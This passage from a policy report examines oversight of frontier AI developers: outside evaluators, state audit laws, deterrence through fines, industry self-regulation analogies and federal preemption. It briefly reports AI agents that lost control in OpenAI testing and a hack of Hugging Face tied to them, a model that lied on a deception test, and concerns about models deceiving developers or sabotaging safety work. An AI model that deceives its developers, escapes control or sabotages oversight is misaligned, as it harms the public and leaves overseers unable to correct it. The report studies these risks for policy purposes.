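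The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could automatically push the nose down if a sensor showed the nose was too high. In 2016, during testing, Boeing changed the software so that it could move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6, and could act at low speeds. It relied on a single sensor. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that some FAA flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers said they did not.

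Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both crashed, and 346 people died.

In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and called the outcome "catastrophic". The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report found that at least some of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew of this result, but none of them told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had felt undue pressure. Congress passed a law in December 2020 that requires the FAA to approve these employees individually and penalizes managers who interfere with them.

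Commercial flying became much safer during decades in which the FAA relied on delegation, so delegation didn't make every aircraft dangerous. The MAX failed because several weaknesses combined: the company chose and managed the people who checked it, those people had reason to keep quiet, and the regulator's engineers assessed a design that had since changed.

METR's and Apollo's researchers are in a better position than Boeing's employees because they don't work for the company they are assessing. But a developer can change a model's safeguards or give it new tools after an assessment, much as Boeing changed MCAS. Evaluators who visit for six weeks will miss later changes unless someone has to report them, while a team that stays inside the company may notice them. Under OpenAI's rules on staff conversations, an employee with bad news about a model may also have to tell the company before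 telling Apollo.

Outside evaluators of AI can't demand documents or refuse certification, as the FAA could with Boeing, so they depend even more on what the developer chooses to tell them.

### California's rules for auditors

California became the first American state to regulate who can audit AI when Governor Newsom signed two laws on September 9, 2026. Mondaq explains how the laws fit together.

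Starting January 1, 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone in California to register with the state's Government Operations Agency before selling or carrying out a covered AI audit. A covered audit checks the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. This presumably includes checking whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework, but probably not work like METR's study of Anthropic's research speed.

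The law also bars auditors from taking a job if a financial, business or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and from evaluating their own earlier work. They can't assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months. Each report must describe the limits of the audit and state whether the company followed its own safety standards, and auditors must keep their records for at least ten years. The agency can remove violators from the registry and refer them to the attorney general.

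SB 813 creates a voluntary credential on top of registration. To become an independent verification organization, an auditor must show the agency that it has expertise in assessing AI risks. It must then report each year on its methods and on any funding that bears on its independence. In a lawsuit over harm from a company's model, the fact that the company had an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Courts have yet to decide how much weight to give such an audit, but the provision gives developers some reason to pay for an audit the law doesn't require.

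Neither law requires developers to get an audit, though Illinois will require one from 2028. A California company that wants an audit can still choose and pay its own auditor. The same arrangement failed in Gujarat, where auditors were also officially certified. Registration may keep out incompetent firms and the most obvious conflicts of interest, but honest firms can still lose customers to lenient ones.

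Newsom sped things up on September 18 with Executive Order N-9-26, which brought forward some of the deadlines by about a year. The agency must publish the criteria for the voluntary credential by May 1, 2027, and open the registry the same year. (Mondaq gives both May 1 and December 1 as the date for the registry.) The order also convened a group of experts and set November 16, 2026 as the deadline for sending the governor recommendations on four ideas:

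- placing verification organizations on site at frontier developers;
- having these organizations verify developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- creating a "kill switch" for frontier models that the government would verify;
- extending incident reports to cover more losses of control.

The first would change the most, because an evaluator with a legal right of access would no longer need the developer to invite it back. It can't happen quickly, since no organization can get the credential until the agency sets the requirements for it.

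Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organizations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan worries more that voluntary testing will be a performance to reassure the public. The law could address both concerns by requiring access and leaving the evaluator free to decide what to investigate, which would make it harder for the company to plan for the minimum.

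### How few evaluators there are

METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports, has a team inside the company, assesses OpenAI's largest training run and investigated the Hugging Face attack. One nonprofit therefore does much of the outside scrutiny of the two leading developers, and a mistake in its methods could affect what the public believes about both.

The Hugging Face investigation shows how scarce outside evaluators are. Three researchers, two of them from METR, did the work on site. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI first gave them two days and later invited them back, for six days in total. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, added that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

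Staffing the top tier of access at every American frontier developer would take far more people. If each of the five to ten developers had a team of six, the country would need 30 to 60 on-site evaluators, plus anyone needed to repeat their checks. Few people have the necessary skills, and many of them already work for developers or would need a cooling-off period before assessing a former employer. O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues also advise evaluators to draw on specialists in fields from cybersecurity to mental health, and to examine a company's internal incentives as well as its models.

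Compliance auditors are much easier to find. Under AB 1405, licensed accountants in good standing automatically satisfy some of the independence and reporting requirements. An accounting firm can check whether the right executive signed a risk assessment before a release, or whether a developer reported an incident on time. It would struggle to judge Apollo's fourth claim, that OpenAI could detect a model's reasoning if the model planned to undermine the company. If states require audits faster than people can train as evaluators, most of the new audits will be compliance audits.

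## Making broken commitments costly

An auditor's finding changes little if a developer can ignore it without consequence. Most promises about frontier AI have carried no penalty for breaking them, and several groups of researchers have checked how well companies kept them.

### The record on voluntary promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed voluntary commitments to the Biden White House by July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company shared safety information with the government, and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored every company separately, agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 answers, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

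OpenAI came top with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple, the last to sign, got 13.3%, and the average was 53%. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which is also good advertising. But 11 of them published no sufficient evidence that they protected model weights. (The paper puts the average for that promise at 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only 17% is possible given its scores for individual companies.)

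These scores measure public evidence, not compliance. A company that guarded its weights well and said nothing about it would get a zero, while one that made no images or audio passed most of the watermarking questions automatically. The study also has no scores from before the promises, so it can't show that the promises changed anything. Wang and colleagues suspect that the earliest signatories scored better because the promises were closer to what those companies already did.

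The Seoul commitments included a promise that is easier to check, which was to publish a safety framework. Twenty companies eventually signed. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of them had not published a framework, including all three Chinese signatories.

The frameworks that did appear commit companies to fairly little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have done much better. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most also used phrases such as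 "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development, which makes it nearly impossible to prove that a company broke its commitment.

The most recent broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. For their safety frameworks alone, Anthropic got a B- and OpenAI a C+. The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause.

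These grades depend more on judgment than Wang and colleagues' scores do. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. It is also a campaigning organization, and one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organized.

### Alleged breaches of SB 53

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by breaking its own framework. It was the first prominent allegation of this kind against a developer. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity. The group said the framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving OpenAI or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have them in place.

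OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only if a model can also work by itself for long periods, which it believed this one could not (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and admitted that it had no definitive test for this ability. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives the Midas Project's side and points out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model ships.

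In September the Midas Project made a further allegation, which Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026) relays from Fortune. In a framework published in May, OpenAI said it would rate every new model from one to three on each of four risks, including loss of control. The Midas Project found no such ratings in the safety reports for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says it complied with the law and assessed these models under its older Preparedness Framework, which, according to the Midas Project, has no separate assessment for loss of control. It is easy to verify that the reports lack the ratings, but this may not prove a breach, since OpenAI could have assigned ratings without publishing them.

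Gallagher also accuses Google of releasing a much stronger version of a Gemini model in February without publishing new risk evaluations. Google replied that the earlier model's evaluations applied to the new version and that it had done additional ones before launch.

The clearest case came before SB 53 took effect. xAI's August 2025 framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. Within days, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time, according to Gallagher. Drew credits the discovery to another watchdog, AI Lab Watch, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model made for coding.

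xAI was easy to catch because it had promised a number. If the law punishes companies only for breaking promises they write themselves, their lawyers have a reason to keep the promises vague. A minimum standard for what a framework must promise would reduce that incentive.

No fine under SB 53 has become public, and California's largest case against a frontier developer relies on older law. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face attack and related incidents, claiming a public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law. The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly. OpenAI says the suit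 singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

Bonta may have had practical reasons to use older law. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so it might not count as a loss-of-control incident under SB 53, and that law's fines are small. He can ask for much more in this suit. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it operates and give up any profits from practices he considers risky.

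### When a penalty outweighs the gain

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker set out the basic logic of deterrence. A penalty deters a company that cares only about money if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from the breach.

"Detection" here has to include proof and punishment, since a breach that officials notice but don't pursue costs the company nothing.

A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, about the rate Gallagher gives for Anthropic in early 2026, takes in roughly $1.67 billion a month. If it skips a test that its framework requires and so releases a model a month early, it might raise that month's revenue by 5%, or $83 million. If it keeps 60% of this after paying to run the model, the breach is worth $50 million. The 5% and the 60% are illustrative.

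New York's fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That maximum is $600 million for this developer. The table shows each fine multiplied by the chance that the developer has to pay it. A fine deters the breach only if the result is above $50 million.

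| Chance of detection | New York, first violation | New York, later violation | EU, maximum fine | EU, a tenth of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 million | $3 million | $600 million | $60 million |
| 50% | $500,000 | $1.5 million | $300 million | $30 million |
| 10% | $100,000 | $300,000 | $60 million | $6 million |
| 5% | $50,000 | $150,000 | $30 million | $3 million |

Even if detection were certain, New York's fine for a single violation would be smaller than the developer's gain. The state would have to prove 18 separate violations to offset that gain. Fines in the first version of the RAISE Act were ten times as high, but a single violation would still have been profitable. SB 53's maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million before the bill passed, according to a California Assembly analysis, and neither amount would have offset the gain.

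The EU's maximum fine deters violations if the chance of detection is above about 8.3%. But the Commission can impose a smaller fine, and if it imposed a tenth of the maximum, the chance of detection would have to be above 83%.

How well a fine deters a breach depends on what the developer gains from the breach, which can be small. Gallagher says a $1 million penalty does little to deter OpenAI, which investors value at $730 billion, but leaving a section out of a safety report might save only $50,000 in staff time. A $1 million fine would deter that omission as long as the chance of paying it is above 5%. The state fines may therefore be large enough to make developers publish documents, but not to make them delay a profitable release.

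The chance of detecting a broken commitment inside a company is probably low. Only the attorney general can sue a developer for failing to comply with SB 53, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Enforcement therefore depends on the staff and priorities of one office. Anthropic had argued that lying about compliance with a framework should be explicitly illegal. SB 53 bans false statements but exempts those a company made reasonably and in good faith.

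California Attorney General Rob Bonta told Reuters in February that his office was building an AI accountability program (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). New York is less prepared to enforce its rules. The Paypers reports that a state spokesperson declined to say how the state would act even against companies that fail to register.

Making companies give up their profits when they are caught, as Bonta wants, can't by itself make a breach unprofitable on average, because companies that escape detection keep the whole gain. There has to be a fine as well. In the example, the fine would have to exceed $50 million if the chance of detection were 50%, and $450 million if it were 10%.

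Becker's condition leaves out some reasons for a company to keep its commitments. Customers may leave if it breaks its word, staff may resign, and some executives want to keep their promises anyway. The condition also leaves out some gains from breaking a commitment, such as a lasting lead over a competitor, which could be worth far more than one month's sales.

### Steps between a small fine and a ban

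Graduated sanctions, one of Ostrom's design principles, start small and grow if a breach is serious or repeated. Ayres and Braithwaite describe a regulator that begins with persuasion and warnings, moves on to fines if those fail, and can finally suspend or revoke a license. Most companies comply early because they can see that harsher penalties would follow. Companies also know that a regulator with only a drastic penalty will hesitate to use it.

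American authorities have both extremes for frontier AI and little in between. SB 53's fines are trivial for a large developer, while June's export-control directive took Claude Fable 5 off the market. Several measures could fill the gap:

1. Public notice. An agency could publish the commitment, the evidence that the company broke it and the company's reply. Watchdogs already do something like this, but they can't compel evidence or settle what an ambiguous framework requires.
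2. Closer inspection. An agency could demand more frequent reports or place an evaluator inside the company at the company's expense. California took a step in this direction with the subpoena described in California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The state says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Inspection also makes later penalties more effective, because it raises the chance of detecting the next breach.
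3. Loss of government contracts. A government could stop buying from a developer until it fixes the problem.
4. Restricted release. The developer could sell the model only to vetted customers, or stop offering a dangerous feature, until an outside evaluator confirms the repair.

Contracts are a risky tool because an agency can also use them to punish caution. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after its concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance led it to refuse unrestricted use of its model. A law could reduce this risk by letting an agency exclude a developer from contracts only after someone outside that agency publishes a finding.

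Restricted release fits the offense well. If a developer gained a month by skipping a test, keeping the model off general sale for a month takes away roughly what it gained, and nobody has to estimate the profit. But the restriction has to be longer when detection is less likely. If the chance of detection is 50%, it would have to last more than two months. If the chance is 10%, it would have to last more than ten months, and competitors would probably have overtaken the model by then.

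Florida's attorney general sought a stronger restriction, a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

The EU has more of the middle steps. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and ask the developer to restrict or withdraw it. A developer that refuses can be fined up to the same 3% ceiling.

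A regulator shouldn't always start with the lightest penalty. New York's maximum penalty rises after a first violation, but a company whose AI agents shut down a hospital shouldn't be treated leniently because it had a clean record.

### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and all of them joined. The title of Joseph Rees's study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to the utilities' belief that another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry.

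INPO's inspection teams include experienced staff from other utilities. They visit each plant about every two years, watch people work and grade the plant from 1 to 5. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but Rees describes an annual meeting at which its president showed them to the industry's chief executives, company by company. A bad grade embarrassed chief executives in front of their peers. It can also raise a utility's premiums, because the utilities' mutual insurer takes the grades into account.

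Safety improved a great deal. According to industry figures, the average reactor had more than seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than two by the early 1990s. Rees gives INPO much of the credit. It is hard to say how much INPO deserves, because every utility belonged to it, leaving him no non-members for comparison, and because the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also tightened its rules after the accident.

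Rees's account of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, shows how much INPO's peer pressure depended on the NRC. INPO criticized the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and the utility needed the NRC's permission to restart. INPO then told the utility's board that its recovery plan was inadequate, and the company's top executives soon left.

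### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry began its Responsible Care program in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members of the main trade association had to adopt codes on pollution, safety and dealing with neighbors. They assessed their own progress, and no outsider had to check their assessments. During the 1990s the association did not publicly expel any member for breaking the codes.

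Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the program in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members. After the program began, members did not reduce their pollution faster than other companies, and may have done so more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation without explicit sanctions attracts companies that want the reputation without the effort.

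Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found a worse result in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013). They followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the program. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to roughly four years of lost progress.

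Comparing members with outsiders is difficult because companies chose whether to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger therefore predicted whether a company would be a member from the characteristics of its other plants. Their estimate assumes that those characteristics affect a plant's pollution only through membership, which is questionable because plants with the same owner also share managers and budgets. The two studies disagree about how badly members did, but neither found that the program reduced pollution.

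The same two economists reached a more favorable conclusion about accidents in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), which estimated that the program prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%. A possible explanation is that companies followed the parts of the program that also protected them. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and makes the news, while the neighbors bear most of the harm from pollution.

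If AI developers behave similarly, they will put more effort into preventing a break-in that leads to a lawsuit than into running a safety test that nobody outside the company would notice they had skipped.

### What AI developers have

AI developers have some of the shared fate that held INPO together, but they don't inspect one another. Their closest equivalent to INPO is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes technical reports. Its six members averaged 74.4% in Wang and colleagues' study, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. This gap doesn't show that membership helps, because the members include the largest developers, which have the most staff to write the documents that earn points. Embedded evaluators do some of the work of INPO's inspectors, but only at Anthropic and OpenAI, and they don't grade companies on a common scale.

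Regulators have the most power over developers in Europe, where the European Commission can impose large fines and act against a model. American authorities can sue, or use export controls as they did in June, but no agency licenses developers under published safety rules as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors. The White House Accord has no penalties, like the chemical industry's Responsible Care program in its early years, but it does require an outside assessment, which Responsible Care lacked in its first decade.

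Developers also have no common insurer that bases premiums on inspections. Legislators could encourage one to form by requiring developers to insure against catastrophic incidents, as Congress has required of reactor operators since 1957. The insurer would still need to know which developers were careful, and no one yet inspects them all.

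## Dividing authority among states, Washington and Brussels

California can fine a developer that ignores its own safety framework. New York will be able to do the same from January 2027, and Illinois from 2028. The EU has separate rules for the same models, and Congress is considering a law that could replace some of the state rules.

### What several authorities offer and what they cost

A second authority is useful when the first does nothing. California's attorney general would not say whether he was investigating the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI had broken its framework. If a similar claim comes up next year, New York could pursue it without waiting for him. From 2028, a first violation in California, New York and Illinois could also bring combined penalties of up to $5 million, including up to $3 million in Illinois.

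Several authorities can also try different rules and compare the results, which is one of the main attractions of polycentric governance.

Frontier developers can't easily escape New York's law by moving, because it covers models that people use in New York, wherever the developer has its offices. A developer would have to give up the state's customers. The usual worry is that companies will move to wherever the rules are weakest, as Citibank did with its credit card business. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that a national bank could charge customers anywhere the interest rate its home state allowed. South Dakota then lifted its limit, and Citibank moved the business there.

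New York, like California, can accept federal incident-reporting standards in place of its own, as the law firm Davis Polk notes. This saves developers from reporting twice, but if the federal standard is weaker than the state's, they will choose it.

Overlap can also leave nobody responsible for the most important question, which is whether a developer's framework is good enough. California's attorney general, Illinois's auditors and New York's new office will all deal with the framework, but none of them has to answer that question, and each might assume that another is doing so.

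### One developer, four sets of rules

The table lists the framework and audit duties of a hypothetical developer that has annual revenue of $20 billion, sells its models in all three states and the EU, and has signed the EU's code of practice.

| Duty | California | New York | Illinois | EU code | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write and follow a safety framework | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | Yes | Duplicated |
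| Publish the framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | A summary, if needed to manage risk; the AI Office gets the full text | Mostly duplicated |
| Review it every year | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Duplicated |
| Explain major changes publicly within 30 days | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but the AI Office gets the new version | Duplicated among the states |
| Report on each new model | Publicly | Publicly | Publicly | To the AI Office, in more detail | Partly duplicated |
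| Have outsiders test the model | No, only disclose their role | No, only disclose their role | No, only disclose their role | Usually | EU only |
| Judge the risk acceptable before release | No | No | No | Yes | EU only |
| Hire an outside compliance auditor every year | No | No | From January 2028 | No | Illinois only |

Obeying one of these duties does not require breaking another, so the developer can write one framework that meets the strictest version of each requirement and send it to everyone. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk in the same way. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three states have in effect set a national standard.

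Other lawyers put more weight on the differences. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls New York's law "another unique state standard", mainly because of its shorter deadline for reporting incidents. New York's office can also write regulations, so its requirements could diverge from California's without new legislation.

The EU asks for more than the states do. Its code covers harmful manipulation, such as using a model to distort people's beliefs on a large scale, which isn't a catastrophic risk under the state laws. The code also calls for independent evaluators to test a model unless the model is at least as safe as one the developer has already assessed, or the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

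Illinois's unique contribution is its audit requirement. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor must check both the developer's compliance with the act and the internal controls meant to ensure it. The duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Legislators postponed the start from 2027. According to the local news site Rewind 93.5, they also clarified who could act as an auditor and how to protect confidential information, in response to concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic and others.

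The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* also requires a framework to address how the developer reviews its safeguards before using a model "extensively internally", as well as before deploying it. A developer could comply with all of this for much less than it would cost to delay a release by a month. The larger cost may come later if four authorities interpret the same framework differently.

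### Trying to override the states without Congress

The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can override state laws by passing a statute. The Senate rejected one attempt in July 2025, voting 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That November, President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*).

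Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on December 11, 2025, has two main tools against state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). It requires the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge those laws. It also denies states with "onerous" AI laws the federal broadband program money that isn't needed for building networks.

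The order can't repeal a state law, so the task force still has to persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute or regulation. There is no federal frontier safety statute for it to conflict with. An expert quoted in IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* said of a draft of the order that the Justice Department has historically intervened when Congress had already set a clear standard.

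In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act is preempted to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

A state may weaken its own AI law without losing in court. Colorado's 2024 law covered AI used in decisions about people, such as hiring, rather than frontier safety. xAI and the Justice Department sued over it, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement. The lawsuits may have encouraged this, but industry had opposed the original law from the start.

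The clearest case of federal pressure comes from Utah. HB 286, by the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, would have required large frontier developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill would also have required a child protection plan for chatbots that minors could foreseeably access and that have at least a million monthly users. A Utah House committee approved it without dissent.

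On February 12, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent Utah's Senate majority leader a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda. KUER (2026), a Utah radio station, reports that the bill's Senate sponsor said the White House had raised national security concerns but did not explain them when asked. The station also reports that the December order had listed child safety as an exception to preemption.

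The bill never got a final vote. Utah Public Radio (2026) reports that the House majority leader moved to set it aside, and that the speaker said he understood the administration's concerns. The memo had no legal force, but it probably helped stop a bill that had been moving easily.

In a joint letter quoted by the law firm Mintz (2026), Republican state lawmakers objected to officials pressing Utah and other states to abandon such bills. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. He plans to bring the bill back in the coming session.

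### What the FRONTIER Act would do

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. These included laws outside frontier safety, such as a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

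Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption was broad enough to make it harmful overall. Twelve days after the draft's release, 203 state legislators asked Congress to remove the preemption. They were 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

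In July the two representatives introduced the frontier safety part as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It borrows the states' compute threshold and most of what they require in a framework, then adds several things:

- A large developer would need a compliance audit every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee couldn't depend on the result.
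- The very largest developers would also hire a federally licensed verifier, which would judge whether their safeguards are adequate. The verifier would report to the Commerce Department at least every six months.
- The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days at first and then, after a written finding, for renewable periods of 90 days.
- Fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation, and state attorneys general who opted in could sue to collect them.

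The verifier would judge whether a framework is good enough, a question the states leave open. The fines are also much larger than the states', but a 30-day violation would cost at most $30 million, less than the $50 million that the developer in the earlier example gained by skipping a test.

A developer counts as large if, over three years, it has both spent at least $1 billion on AI development and earned more than $50 million in revenue. A well-funded company with no sales would therefore be exempt from the framework and audit requirements. Officials could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, even if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power.

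In return, section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could still protect minors, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, set rules for their own purchases, and enforce laws that don't target AI developers. Section 9 covers fewer subjects than the June draft but has no three-year limit, so the preemption would last until Congress changed it.

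The word "new" could mean that states may keep the laws they already have, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause targets statutes like those of California, New York and Illinois. A court would start with the text of the law, so developers and states could spend years arguing over which reading is right.

Section 9 also poses a timing problem because it has no delayed start, while developers would have up to a year after enactment to publish a federal framework and hire an auditor. If the clause covers existing laws, California's requirements could lapse months before the federal ones begin. The duty to use licensed verifiers would start later still, up to a year after Commerce licenses the first one able to take on the work.

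Section 9 also covers developers that the rest of the bill does not. It would bar states from requiring any AI developer to report safety incidents to them, but the federal reporting duty applies only to developers above the compute threshold, so a smaller developer might have no duty to report at all. The clause doesn't mention bans on unsafe releases, so states might still be able to impose them.

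### The November redraft

The midterm elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. On November 19, Trahan released a new summary that changes section 9(b) to floor preemption, under which federal law overrides only weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. The new version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement.

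A federal floor would let states respond to new dangers without waiting for Congress, but someone has to decide which laws are stronger. Illinois requires audits of frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The July bill would require them of developers that meet its spending and revenue tests. Neither rule is more protective in every case, because a developer with high revenue and modest AI spending would need an audit only under Illinois's law, while one with heavy spending and low revenue would need one only under the federal law. The redraft could let a federal agency compare laws one provision at a time, or leave the comparison to the courts. Its full text was still unpublished at the end of November.

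Unless the bill passes before the current Congress ends in early January, it will expire and Trahan will have to reintroduce it. The Democrats' majorities fall short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate in the Senate and the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto, so a new version will probably need Republican support. Keith reports that at a panel in Washington on December 1, neither Fiefia nor Alan Butler, EPIC's director, expected a comprehensive AI law within a year. Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, expected some federal progress.

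### The case for one national standard

CCIA argues that rules that differ by state are expensive to follow, especially for small companies, and may drive some services out of some states. Its main figure is an estimate by its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate depends on CCIA's assumptions.

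Wagener also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. These numbers cover all kinds of AI legislation, so readers can infer little from them about the frontier safety laws, which are few, similar to one another, and place their heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

Schruers's example of a real conflict comes from online safety, where a company may have to verify users' ages while other rules restrict the personal information it can collect to do so. The framework and audit duties in the comparison are easier to reconcile than that. Schruers also worries that states will define AI products differently, which becomes more likely as more of them pass laws.

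The administration argues that excessive state regulation holds back American companies. It has offered little evidence that the frontier safety laws do this, and it offered none in its memo on Utah.

A better argument for a national standard than the cost of compliance is that a catastrophe wouldn't stop at a state border, and federal agencies have classified information that no state can get. Fiefia himself says that Washington should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, a category that would include much of what HB 286 addressed. A federal agency could also employ specialists whom three or four state offices would otherwise compete to hire.

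### The case for state authority

Fiefia's main evidence is that states have passed frontier safety laws while Congress has not. He wants states to keep control over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. The letter from 203 legislators shows that opposition to preemption crosses party lines, but not that state laws make anyone safer.

EPIC mostly makes legal arguments. Butler, a litigator, says that the president cannot eliminate state laws by executive order. The lack of a federal frontier statute supports him, but no court has yet settled how far the administration's legal theories extend. He would accept a federal law that matched the strongest state protections and let courts resolve any direct conflicts in the usual way.

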